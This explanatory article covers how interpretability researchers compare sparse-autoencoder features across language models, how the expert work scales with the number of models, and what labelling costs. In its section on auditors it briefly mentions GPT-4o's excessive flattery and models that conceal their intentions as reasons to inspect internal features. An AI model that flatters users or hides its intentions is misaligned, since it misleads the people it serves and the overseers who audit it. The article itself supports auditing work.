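# How the expert work of comparing models' learned features grows with the number of models

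## What does it mean to compare the features of several models?

Comparing the features of several models means identifying which properties of their input each model represents internally, and which of those properties the models share. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the internal computations of neural networks. Most of the models compared are language models such as Llama, Qwen or Claude, though some of the methods started with models that process images.

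### Activations, features and neurons

A language model splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. The list that the model computes at a given layer for a given input is called an activation. It is a vector, and its length, called the model's width, is usually between several hundred and several thousand.

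A feature is a property of the input that the model represents in its activations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples "is written in French" and "mentions a dog". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses a stricter definition, in which a structure in the activations counts as a feature only if it predicts the presence of a concept and also causally affects what the model does with that concept.

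An analyst usually can't find a model's features by looking at single neurons, which here means single coordinates of the vector. If coordinate 12 were large exactly when the text was in French, and the others were as clear, the analyst could read the model one coordinate at a time. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

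The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A space of d dimensions can have at most d directions at right angles to one another. With more than d features, some directions have to overlap, and a single coordinate then reflects several features. The overlap does little harm if each feature is rare, because few are present at once.

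Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and polysemantic neurons don't prove it. Shi and colleagues point out that a rotation is enough to produce such neurons. If features start at right angles, one per coordinate, and the whole arrangement is rotated, every coordinate then mixes several features, although no two features overlap. Comparing models doesn't require settling this dispute, since on either account the coordinates are the wrong unit and the analyst has to look for directions instead. That features are directions is also an uncertain assumption, because some seem to lie along curved or otherwise more complicated structures, which a method that looks only for directions will describe badly.

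### The sparse autoencoder

Researchers usually find the directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds an activation as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list. The list is called the dictionary, and each numbered entry is a latent. Each latent has its own direction in the activation space and ideally stands for one feature.

Many sparse autoencoders use a rule called TopK, which *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) applied to language models. In simplified notation:

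z = TopK(E(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b

Here x is the activation, x̂ is the rebuilt activation, and b is a learned offset. The encoder E gives every latent a score. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the others to zero, which leaves the short list z. The decoder D multiplies each remaining latent's direction by its score and adds up the results. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) describes this as selecting K vectors from the dictionary and taking their weighted sum. Training adjusts E, D and b to minimize the squared distance between x and x̂ over many activations, without labels for what the latents should mean.

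As a toy example, suppose activations have three coordinates, the dictionary has four latents, k is 2 and the offset is zero. A latent's score is the overlap (the dot product) between its direction and the activation. The model has just processed a French sentence about a cat, and its activation is (3, 2, 0.1).

| Latent | Label | Direction | Score | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mentions a cat | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
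| 2 | French text | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | contains a date | (0, 0, 1) | 0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | computer code | (0.6, 0, −0.8) | 1.72 | 0 |

The decoder returns 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 1, 0) = (3, 2, 0), which differs from the original by 0.1 in one coordinate. The sentence contains no code, but latent 4 still scores 1.72 because its direction overlaps with the direction for cats. TopK removes that false signal. With k = 2, it would also have removed a real signal if the sentence had contained three features.

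Real dictionaries are much longer. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. They penalized active latents during training instead of setting a fixed limit on their number, as TopK does. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on any one token. The rebuilt activations recovered at least 65% of the variation in the originals, so the dictionaries missed up to 35% of it. Comparing two dictionaries therefore means comparing two incomplete lists of what the models represent.

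The label column is the one column of the toy table that doesn't come from training. The sparse autoencoder supplies numbers and directions, and a person or program has to work out what they stand for.

### Why latent 279 of one model has nothing to do with latent 279 of another

*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) describes a latent, number 279, that responds to cats in both DINO, an image model, and CLIP, which handles images and text. Latent 279 stands for the same concept in both models only because they share one dictionary, trained on the two together. With a separate dictionary for each model, latent 279 might have stood for cats in DINO and traffic lights in CLIP.

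The numbering of the latents is arbitrary. Swapping latents 1 and 4 in the toy table, along with their directions and scores, leaves the rebuilt activation unchanged. The training loss is the same for every order, so the final order depends on the random starting values. Renumbering alone wouldn't make two separately trained dictionaries match, because some of their entries differ even when they are trained on the same data.

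An analyst often can't even measure the angle between two models' feature directions, because the vectors have different numbers of coordinates. In the main *SPARC* experiments, for example, DINO's activations have 1,024 coordinates and CLIP's have 768.

Equal widths wouldn't help much either. Sparse autoencoders for language models often work on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. As Barez and colleagues explain, no operation there singles out particular coordinates, so the features may lie along any directions. Two models could have the same features, at the same angles to each other, and still have no coordinate in common.

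An analyst can get around this problem by running both models on the same passages and comparing where their latents are active. But each language model has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and two tokenizers may cut the same word in different places. The tenth token in one model may then cover different text from the tenth token in the other. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) widen a window of tokens in each model until both windows contain the same text, and then pair the activations. Models also differ in scale, so a value that is large in one may be ordinary in another. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, list scale among the differences that any common dictionary has to accommodate.

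### Labelling, matching and checking

A comparison by hand involves three jobs that are easy to run together: labelling the latents, matching them across models and checking the matches.

**Labelling** means writing a short description of what activates a latent. The analyst reads the inputs that activate the latent most and writes down what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues show examples from the top 20 text inputs for each latent they discuss; for one latent, the passages all mention the Golden Gate Bridge. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues took the 50 test images that activated a latent most and counted the labels the dataset already gave them.

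The examples that activate a latent most strongly can mislead, because a latent that is highly active on bridges may be weakly active on many other things. Templeton and colleagues therefore had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade passages from across the range of activity levels, scoring each from 0 to 3 by how well it fitted the proposed description. All of this labelling is done for one model at a time, and the labels can be reused in every later comparison that involves the same dictionary.

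**Matching** means judging that a latent of one model and a latent of another stand for the same feature. Two dictionaries of 8,192 latents each, the size in the main *SPARC* experiments, allow about 67 million possible pairs, too many for anyone to read through. Labels narrow the search to a few candidates but introduce errors. One analyst may write "cats" and another "pets" for the same feature, or both may write "cats" even though one of the two latents also covers lions. Some latents have no partner, and others have several because a dictionary can spread a single feature over multiple entries. For example, Ognev and colleagues found the word "United" on two separate latents of one dictionary.

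**Checking** means testing whether a proposed match is correct. Two latents that are active on the same passages may still affect their models differently. Shi and colleagues warn that a feature with a good description in words may play no part in the network's computation. A more direct test is steering, in which researchers add a latent's direction to the activations while the model is producing text and see how the answers change.

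Jiralerspong and Bricken used steering to test whether features that seemed to belong to only one model really did. They steered one model with a latent's direction, translated that direction into the other model's activation space with a separately trained linear map, and steered the other model with the result. Claude Opus 4.1 then rated the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5, and the researchers validated 25 of the ratings by hand. They used the test to confirm differences, but similar effects would also count in favour of a proposed match.

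The jobs are kept apart because they grow at different rates. Labeling is done on one model at a time, while matching and checking are done on pairs of models. An analyst who adds a tenth model to a collection of nine has one more dictionary to label and up to nine more sets of matches to find and check.

### Who compares models, and for what

Auditors have the most practical interest in comparing models. Developers now routinely release new models, often by refining earlier ones, and according to *Diff Mining* (2026) many behaviours that matter for safety emerge in the later stages of training, when this refining happens. An auditor who has examined the previous version would rather study what changed than start again. Studying the changes is called model diffing, and Jiralerspong and Bricken compare it to the way programmers review changes to code.

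Comparing models' features is useful because it might reveal behaviour nobody thought to test for. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest, as a hypothetical, that it could have caught the excessive flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 before the public saw it. They also note that new releases often have new architectures, so a method that can only compare a model with its own fine-tuned version won't be enough.

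An auditor may not need features for this. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, agree that standard evaluations miss unexpected shifts between versions. They compared a method based on sparse autoencoders with a simpler one, in which a language model describes the behavioural differences in plain words. The simpler method did about as well, and the differences it found were typically more abstract. This is a serious argument against the extra work of internal analysis if the auditor only wants to know how behaviour has changed. The case for features is stronger when outputs may be misleading, as with a model that conceals its intentions, or when the auditor wants something inside the model to monitor or steer.

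Other researchers compare models to learn whether networks trained separately arrive at the same representations. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which models learn similar algorithms but encode them differently, from strong universality, in which their internal representations also converge. They find weak universality better supported. The evidence for strong universality comes mostly from numerical measures of similarity, and recent studies have found those results fragile. This matters because findings about one model should carry over more readily to others if representations do converge. Researchers need to compare many models because a single pair can't settle a claim about models in general.

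Both groups want much the same thing from comparing two models: a list of features that the models share, with the matched latents and the evidence for each match, and a list of features that only one of them has. Jiralerspong and Bricken's comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B provides an example of the second list, although they produced it with a dictionary trained on both models and did no matching by hand. Their list included a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Steering with the Qwen feature increased or decreased censorship on sensitive topics. Strengthening the Llama feature made the model assert American superiority, but steering in the opposite direction produced nothing the researchers could interpret.

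Analysts need to take more care when listing a difference between models than when listing a shared feature. When an analyst finds no partner for a latent, the other model may lack the feature, or its dictionary may have failed to learn it. Templeton and colleagues say that their inventory of Claude 3 Sonnet's features is incomplete, even with up to 34 million latents.

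## How fast does the number of comparisons grow, and must it?

Labelling grows in proportion to the number of models, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of that number. Each of N models can be paired with N − 1 others, and N(N − 1) counts every pair twice, so there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs. If the models arrive one at a time, the N-th adds N − 1 pairs, and the total is the same. Nine models make 36 pairs, and a tenth adds nine more, making 45.

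Whether the pairs dominate the work depends on what each job costs. If labelling one dictionary takes a hours, and matching and checking one pair takes b hours, the total is

aN + bN(N − 1)/2

The second term exceeds the first when N is greater than 1 + 2a/b. If labelling a dictionary takes ten times as long as matching a pair, matching takes more total time than labelling only when there are more than 21 models. If the two jobs take equally long, this happens with more than three. The formula holds b constant, which probably overstates the matching time, since an analyst who has matched the same dictionary eight times should be quicker at the ninth.

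### Layers and groups of models

A dictionary describes one layer, so an analyst who studies L layers of each model has L² combinations of layers to compare for every pair of models. Ten models form 45 pairs, so studying five layers of each model gives 45 × 25 = 1,125 comparisons, but only 50 dictionaries to label.

Comparing only corresponding layers would cut the 1,125 comparisons to 225, but it isn't obvious which layers correspond. Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, studied five small language models with between 17 and 49 layers. Comparing every layer of each model with every layer of the others would have meant 8,122 combinations. Instead, they matched layers by relative depth at five points from the start of each network to its end, which gave 50. For each pair of models, they checked whether texts that lay close together in one model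 also lay close together in the other. The rank correlation between the two sets of distances averaged about 0.65 at the final layer but only 0.33 to 0.45 in the middle of the network. Middle layers paired by depth may therefore have little in common.

The word "combinatorial", sometimes used for this kind of growth, covers very different rates. The number of pairs grows quadratically, so going from 10 models to 20 raises it from 45 to 190, about fourfold. A count that doubled with every added model would grow 1,024-fold over the same increase. The number of groups of models that could share a feature grows at nearly that rate. N models form 2^N groups, or 2^N − N − 1 after excluding the empty group and the N groups with a single member.

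| Count | Formula | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 10 | N = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries to label, one layer each | N | 2 | 4 | 10 | 30 |
| Pairs of models | N(N − 1)/2 | 1 | 6 | 45 | 435 |
| Pairs added by the last model | N − 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 29 |
| Layer comparisons, five layers each | 25N(N − 1)/2 | 25 | 150 | 1,125 | 10,875 |
| Groups that could share a feature | 2^N − N − 1 | 1 | 11 | 1,013 | 1,073,741,793 |

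An analyst doesn't have to examine every group in the last row, because each feature belongs to exactly one group and the dictionaries limit the number of features. Thirty dictionaries of 8,192 latents each hold 245,760 latents in total. If each latent stands for one feature, a shared feature takes up at least two latents, so the analyst can find at most 122,880 shared features. Nearly all of the billion possible groups must therefore be empty.

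An analyst who only wants to know how widely a feature is shared can skip the groups altogether. For their dictionary shared by four models, Ognev and colleagues count the tokens n on which each model selects a latent and compute

N_eff = (sum of the n)² / (sum of the n²)

The score is 4 if all four models select the latent equally often and 1 if only one model ever selects it. If one model selects it 300 times, another selects it 100 times and the other two never do, the score is 1.6. The drawback of this shortcut is that the score doesn't show which models select the latent.

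### What researchers have claimed

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues make the strongest claim about growth in the first version of *SPARC*, writing that comparing models by hand "becomes exponentially more expensive as the number of models grows", but they give no formula. They describe experts, for example pathologists, analysing each model separately and then aligning the findings by hand. For N models, that makes N analyses and at most N(N − 1)/2 alignments, so "exponentially" is best read in its everyday sense of "very fast". In the same introduction, they promise that experts will analyse concepts once instead of repeating the analysis for each architecture, but that repetition grows only linearly. Ognev and colleagues object to work that also grows linearly, saying that researchers typically train and label a new sparse autoencoder for every model.

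Other papers are less specific. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) calls matching separately extracted concepts "labor-intensive" and "limited in scalability" but gives no rate of growth. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhu and Luo, 2026) also mentions limits of scalability and flexibility. The complaint is older than sparse autoencoders. *Manifold* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018), which presented a visual tool for comparing models by their predictions, observed that insights become harder to gather as the number of models increases.

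Achara, Gaintseva and colleagues (2026) make the explicit quadratic claim in *Multi-way Representation Alignment*, where it applies to maps, the matrices that translate one model's activations into another's. A computer fits these maps without an expert, so their argument supports the quadratic count of pairs but doesn't establish how much human labour those pairs need. Quadratic growth in expert work is an inference from the number of pairs, and it holds only if experts must judge every pair separately.

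### One reference model, or each release against the last

Analysts may not have to compare every pair of models, because N − 1 comparisons are enough to link N models together. An analyst can choose one model as the reference and compare every other model with it, which takes 9 comparisons for ten models and 29 for thirty. An auditor who follows a single product can compare each release with its predecessor, which also takes N − 1 comparisons.

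With ten models, either design leaves 36 of the 45 pairs unexamined. Suppose Llama is the reference, and Qwen and a second Chinese model both have a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party that Llama lacks. The analyst will list the feature as a difference from Llama in each comparison, but won't be able to tell from the results that the two Chinese models share it. Gabriel and colleagues make a related objection, that fitting every model onto one fixed target makes that target a "privileged reference".

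A gap in a dictionary also matters more when that dictionary is the reference. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that even training the same sparse autoencoder twice can produce different concepts, so the reference dictionary may lack a feature by chance. All N − 1 comparisons would then miss that feature, whereas an analyst comparing all pairs could still match it among the other models.

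A reference model can also bias the choice of models to study. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) included a model in its main study only if the model's activations mapped well onto Llama-3.2-3B's. This test can't show whether two rejected models would have matched each other.

Comparing only successive releases causes different errors. If a feature is present in release 1, absent from release 2 and present again in release 3, the auditor sees one lost feature and one new one, and may never learn that an old behaviour has returned. Missed matches also accumulate along the chain. If each comparison finds 90% of the true matches, and the misses are independent, the auditor can trace only about 39% of the features present in all ten releases from the first to the last (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39).

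### Two good matches can make a bad one

Both designs assume that if a latent in A matches one in B, and that one matches a latent in C, then the latents in A and C match too. This is always true of identical features. But analysts and programs usually accept matches that are merely close, and the latents in A and C can each be close to the one in B without being close to each other.

Suppose an analyst runs three models on the same passages and records the activity of latent a in model A, latent b in model B and latent c in model C on each passage. The correlation between two latents is 1 if their activity rises and falls in exact proportion, and 0 if there is no linear relation. The analyst then subtracts each latent's average activity from its recorded values and rescales the results to length 1. This makes each latent a unit vector with one coordinate per passage, and the correlation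 between two latents is their dot product.

Let r be the correlation between a and b, and s the correlation between b and c. Split a and c into a part along b and a part at right angles to it:

a = rb + √(1 − r²) u

c = sb + √(1 − s²) v

Here u and v are unit vectors at right angles to b. Multiplying out gives

a · c = rs + √(1 − r²) √(1 − s²) (u · v)

The comparisons with B don't constrain u · v, which can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The correlation between a and c is therefore at least rs − √((1 − r²)(1 − s²)). If both known correlations are 0.8, the lowest possible correlation between a and c is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. The correlation is 0.64 if the leftover parts u and v are unrelated, and 1 if they coincide.

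Ordinary latents can produce the bad cases. Suppose b is active on passages about cats or dogs, a only on those about cats, and c only on those about dogs, and treat each latent as on or off. If cats and dogs are equally common, both rare, and never in the same passage, then a and c each correlate with b at about 0.71, but their correlation with each other is about zero. An analyst who accepts matches at 0.7 or above would match both a and c to b, and conclude that the cat latent in A is the same as the dog latent in C.

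The guaranteed correlation falls as the chain gets longer. A correlation of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees between two vectors, and in the worst case the angles add up. After three links the total is 111 degrees, whose cosine is −0.35, so the correlation between the two ends of the chain could be negative. To guarantee 0.8 between the first release and the tenth, an auditor would need a correlation of about 0.997 at each of the nine steps.

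### Going round in a circle

A direct comparison of A and C can expose such errors. Suppose latent 12 of A matches latent 40 of B, and latent 40 of B matches latent 7 of C. Matching C directly with A should then lead from latent 7 back to latent 12, a property called cycle consistency. If the loop ends at latent 95 of A instead, at least one of the three matches is wrong, or one feature is spread over latents 12 and 95 in A's dictionary. In the pet example, C's dog latent would presumably match a dog latent in A, and the analyst would notice that the loop hadn't returned to cats.

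A closed loop is weaker evidence than a broken one because latents for different features can still match. For example, if every legal text in the test passages is also long, a latent for legal text and two latents for long passages can all match one another. Repeating the same comparisons won't separate them, but using different passages might.

The check requires extra comparisons. A set of N − 1 comparisons that links all the models contains no loops, so neither the reference design nor the successive-release design allows the check. Every comparison beyond N − 1 closes a loop. For ten models, the all-pairs design includes 36 of these extra comparisons, but a lab doesn't have to make them all. It could compare nine models with a reference, draw five of the remaining pairs at random, match those directly, and count how often the direct matches contradict the inferred ones. If they rarely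 do, the case for making the other 31 comparisons is weak.

Maps between activations have the same problem. Achara and colleagues note that separately fitted maps often violate cycle consistency, so translating from one model to another can give different results depending on which models come in between.

### A common space

Achara and colleagues connect every model to a common space that belongs to none of them. Each model needs one map into the space and one map out, so N models need 2N maps. Direct translation needs a separate map for each direction of each pair, or N(N − 1). With two models, the common space takes more maps than direct translation (four instead of two), and with three the counts are equal. Ten models need 20 maps instead of 90, and thirty need 60 instead of 870. Kim and colleagues also use one map in and one map out per model. If the maps are pure rotations, each is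 trivial to reverse, so fitting one per model is enough.

Generalized Procrustes analysis is one way to build such a space. It runs all the models on the same inputs, rotates each model's activations toward the average activations across models, recomputes the average, and repeats until the average barely changes. No single model serves as the reference.

Gabriel and colleagues compared this space with direct maps between five models. They fitted 20 direct maps, one in each direction for each of the ten pairs, and one rotation per model into the common space. They then translated a text's activation from one model to another and tried to find the same text among 32 candidates, where guessing succeeds about 3% of the time. At the final layer, the common space succeeded in 91% and 93% of cases on two sets of texts, and the direct maps in 82% and 85%. In the middle layers, on the first of those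 sets, the direct maps did clearly better, with 56% to 67% against 26% to 40%. A rotation can only turn a model's activations as a whole, whereas a direct map can also stretch and mix them, which seems to matter where the models are less alike. The results show that using fewer maps can reduce accuracy, but with only 128 texts to fit on, they show little about what a richer common space could do in the middle layers.

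Translating between two models through other models sometimes works better than mapping directly. Achara and colleagues deliberately trained two image classifiers on different views of the data, so that a direct map between them worked badly. They then placed both in a common space with other models and translated through it. As they added models to the space, a simple classifier trained on one model's activations became more accurate on the other's. This result is compatible with the worst-case bound for chained matches because they fitted all the models together instead of fixing the links one at a time.

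A common space of rotations also makes cycle consistency automatic. Write Ω for each model's rotation and Ωᵀ for its reverse. Translating from model n to model k and on to model m gives

(ΩₘΩₖᵀ)(ΩₖΩₙᵀ) = ΩₘΩₙᵀ

because the two middle rotations cancel. The result is the same as translating directly, whichever model k is. It is also the same if the rotation for k is badly wrong. The check that exposes errors in pairwise matches therefore can't expose them here, and researchers have to test the translations on new inputs, as Gabriel and colleagues did.

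The computation still involves pairs of models. When Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues train a shared dictionary, their loss includes a term for every ordered pair, in which one model's latents are used to reconstruct the other model's activation. Ognev and colleagues do the same with four models, which gives twelve such terms. Thasarathan and colleagues reduce the computation by choosing one model at random at each training step and reconstructing every model's activation from its latents, which takes N reconstructions per step for N models. The quadratic growth then falls on computation, which is preferable to having an expert read quadratically more examples.

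An expert could also build a common space by hand, as a catalogue with one entry per feature, and place each new model's latents in it. This takes N rounds of placement and no separate matching of pairs. The catalogue grows little if later models mostly have features already in it, but if most of each model's features are new, the expert has to search a longer list each time and the total work becomes quadratic again. The entries also need fixed definitions. If an entry starts as "cats" and the expert adds a latent for pets from the second model and then one for dogs from the third, the entry ends up grouping cats with dogs, as a chain of loose matches would.

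## How much expert time does the manual work take?

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how long an expert takes to compare features across models, so estimates of the hours needed to label one dictionary or match one pair of models are guesses. Researchers have timed people on smaller tasks, mostly recognizing what a single unit of an image model responds to, and Anthropic has given a rough figure for a larger task. These figures help in judging whether a guess is reasonable.

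### Crowd workers and image models

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether people find the insides of larger and newer image models easier to understand. They drew 84 units (roughly, neurons) at random from each of nine models and paid crowd workers to answer questions about them. For each question, a worker saw nine images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it least, then picked which of two new images activated it strongly. Thirty people answered questions about each unit. The published data contain more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people, and 76,000 of them passed the quality checks.

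Workers answered correctly about 80% of the time when the examples were photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither larger models nor larger training sets made the units easier to understand. None of the newer models did better than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

A session consisted of 40 scored questions plus practice questions and attention checks, and it paid $2.79 at a target rate of $15 an hour. That implies about 11 minutes per session, or 17 seconds per scored question, and a little over 8 minutes of paid time for the 30 answers on one unit. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost around $25,000. GoogLeNet is a small model, and this testing would not produce labels for any of its units.

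The question that took seventeen seconds was also easy, because the new images were among the most and least activating in the whole dataset. When the researchers used slightly less extreme images for two of the models, accuracy fell sharply. Workers had learned to recognize the images that activate the unit most, but had learned little about how it responds to more typical ones. Writing a label that also holds for images that activate the unit less strongly should therefore take longer.

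Participants could answer some questions correctly without understanding the unit. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on two of the nine models but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the activation range, which carried little information about the unit. Participants still answered correctly 60% of the time for one model and 54% for the other, because they could rule out an image that resembled the least activating examples. If each model's score is measured from its own baseline instead of from 50%, the order of the two models reverses.

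In their own study, published in May 2026, Colin and colleagues dropped the choice between two images and tested the latents of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. They used six image models, two trained on labelled images and four foundation models, which learn from broad data and serve as a base for many applications. Participants saw examples of what activates a latent, then either clicked on the part of a new image where they expected the latent to be active or wrote a short description of what it stood for.

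The researchers recruited about 440 people, who spent 10 to 13 minutes each and received $2.95. The analysis covers some 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the checks, or about 36 per person. Averaged over both tasks, and including the instructions and practice, a response took 17 to 22 seconds. The whole dataset therefore represents only about 60 to 80 hours of useful work. (Colin and colleagues describe the 2023 study as covering 80 features per model and 720 in all, slightly fewer than the original paper reports.)

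All four foundation models scored below the conventionally trained model of the same size. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, that model scored 86 and the foundation models scored between 71 and 80. A model's performance on standard vision tasks didn't predict how understandable its latents were.

The written descriptions are closer to an analyst's labels, and they weren't very consistent. About three people described each latent, and software scored how similar their descriptions were in meaning. The typical score was between 0.43 and 0.52, depending on the model, on a scale where identical texts score 1. People were also poor judges of their own descriptions, as they were most confident about the latents of DINOv2, whose descriptions agreed the least. Differently worded labels are therefore weak evidence that two latents stand for different features.

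To select comparable latents, Colin and colleagues fixed a set of 559 images and, for each image, took the three latents that mattered most to each model's classification. They used the results to compare average scores. No participant had to decide whether a DINOv2 latent and a CLIP latent stood for the same feature, so the study doesn't report how long it takes to match latents across models.

The same paper includes a pilot on how to spend a limited budget, which applies only partly to comparing features. The researchers used responses on 80 neurons of one model to simulate cheaper designs. Full data on 30 neurons gave a more reliable estimate of the model's average score than three answers per neuron on a single image. It therefore makes sense to spread the work over many features when rating a model as a whole. But an analyst who compares features needs each label to be right, because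 an error in one label can spoil every match that depends on it.

### A few hours per circuit

The best-known figure for expert time concerns circuits, which are groups of features and the links through which they influence one another and the model's answer. For example, when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude activates features for Dallas being in Texas and connects them to a feature for Austin being the capital of Texas. Researchers confirmed this by replacing the Texas features with California ones, which changed the model's answer to "Sacramento".

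According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (March 2025), understanding the circuits found in a model took "a few hours of human effort", even for prompts of only tens of words. Those circuits covered just a fraction of the model's computation on the prompts. If "a few" means three, tracing one prompt through ten models would take 30 hours before anyone compared the results. The work may be faster now, since Anthropic suggested at the time that AI assistance might help.

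This figure doesn't convert into minutes per label, because an analyst of circuits examines many features at once and only needs to know what each one does on a particular prompt, whereas a label should hold for any text. Other researchers who complain about how much work labelling takes don't give times. *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025), for instance, calls training, labelling and validating a dictionary for every new model a growing "transparency tax".

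### Labels from a language model

The largest dictionaries are too big to label by hand. The biggest one that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet has about 34 million latents, of which roughly 65% were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Labelling the remaining 12 million at five minutes each would take about 980,000 hours, or nearly 500 years of full-time work. Researchers therefore leave most labelling to language models.

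Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline that generates explanations of latents. The software runs the model being studied on 10 million tokens of text and records where each latent is active. It then gives a language model 40 short excerpts that activate the latent, with the activating words marked, and prompts it to explain the latent. For one latent that was active on phrases such as "will return to" and "were forced to retreat", the explanation was prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often indicating a return or reversal.

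The last step is to score the label. A language model reads the label and has to predict where the latent is active, and the software compares the predictions with the recorded activity. Three of the tests work as follows:

- In detection, the language model decides which of several passages activate the latent.
- In fuzzing, it sees passages with some words marked and decides whether the marks are on the right words.
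- In simulation, an older and more expensive test, it predicts how active the latent is on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

Using more than one test can reveal what is wrong with a label. Suppose a latent is active on the word "bank" only in passages about rivers, but its label is just "the word bank". The label may do well in fuzzing because it identifies the right word, but it will do worse in detection if the test includes passages about money.

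A label can score very well and still be much too broad, because most latents are rarely active. Suppose a latent is active in one passage out of 10,000, and its label fits all of those passages but also 1% of the others. The label would be 99.5% accurate on a detection test with equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages. Yet in ordinary text, only about 1% of the passages that fit the label would activate the latent.

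Writing labels is cheap. Paulo and colleagues put the cost at $200 for a million latents, or 0.02 cents each. Later figures are higher, mainly because of longer prompts, more requests or more expensive language models. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) reports that labelling a whole dictionary for GPT-2, with about 25,000 latents, would cost $65 with GPT-4o-mini and $1,088 with GPT-4o. Both figures assume the same number of tokens, so the difference comes entirely from OpenAI's prices.

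A language model can also revise its own labels. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), the system proposes a label, writes new test passages, checks whether they activate the latent, criticizes the label and tries again, running this cycle four times. This took 13 requests and about 17,000 tokens per latent and cost $0.006, 34 times as much as a single attempt. With the most capable language models, the projected cost is under $0.13 per latent.

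Checking feature descriptions carefully can cost more than writing them. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for interpretable latents in Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure. A language model judged each of 141 latents in repeated trials, at a total cost of $28.76, or about 20 cents per latent. Only about 17 were interpretable. Most of the money therefore went on latents that yielded no usable feature, and an expert would have wasted time on them too.

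| Source | Job | Language model | Cost per latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | One attempt at a label | Llama 3.1 70B | $0.0002 |
| *Semantic Regexes* | One attempt at a label | GPT-4o-mini | $0.003 |
| *Semantic Regexes* | One attempt at a label | GPT-4o | $0.04 |
| *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* | Label with four revisions | GPT-4o-mini | $0.006 |
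| *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* | Label with four revisions | Most capable models | under $0.13 |
| *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* | Repeated judging, without writing the label | Not specified here | $0.20 |

The Boltz-1 researchers also calculated what they would have saved by judging only stable latents, which can be identified only by training more than one dictionary. The total cost would have fallen to $2.94, and the cost per interpretable latent from $1.69 to $0.33, but the search would have found only about nine interpretable latents instead of 17. That may be acceptable to someone who wants examples of interpretable features. It is riskier when comparing models, because a discarded latent could be a feature that only one of them has.

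### What the expert still does

With automated labelling, an expert still has to choose which latents deserve attention and deal with wrong labels. Some of the errors are predictable. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the most activating examples tend to be too narrow, while labels based on examples from the whole activation range can be too vague to be useful. Their excerpts were only 32 tokens long, so they expect the method to miss features that depend on longer passages.

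Other latents are easier to understand from what they make the model write than from what activates them. Paulo and colleagues cite one in Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model, that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but they found no simple description of the inputs that activate it. An expert can find out what such a latent does by steering with it, and the pipeline includes an automated version of that test.

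Researchers often have software label a sample of latents and look closely at only a small selection themselves. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo label about 200 latents from each dictionary of 46,080 and GPT-3.5 Turbo score the labels. They interpreted only a few groups of latents by hand. The sample was large enough for their purpose, which was to compare how interpretable the dictionaries were on average.

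### An example with ten models

Suppose an expert wants to compare 200 latents from each of ten models, and software has already suggested one possible match for each latent in every pair of models. Assume that labelling a latent takes 5 minutes and judging a suggested match takes 3 minutes.

Labelling the 2,000 latents takes 167 hours. Judging the 200 nominations for each pair of models takes 10 hours, so all 45 pairs take 450 hours. Matching nine models to a single reference model takes only 90 hours, but it has the drawbacks of relying on one model.

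| Expert hours | All pairs | One reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | 167 | 167 |
| Matching | 450 | 90 |
| Total | 617 | 257 |
| Added by an eleventh model | 117 | 27 |

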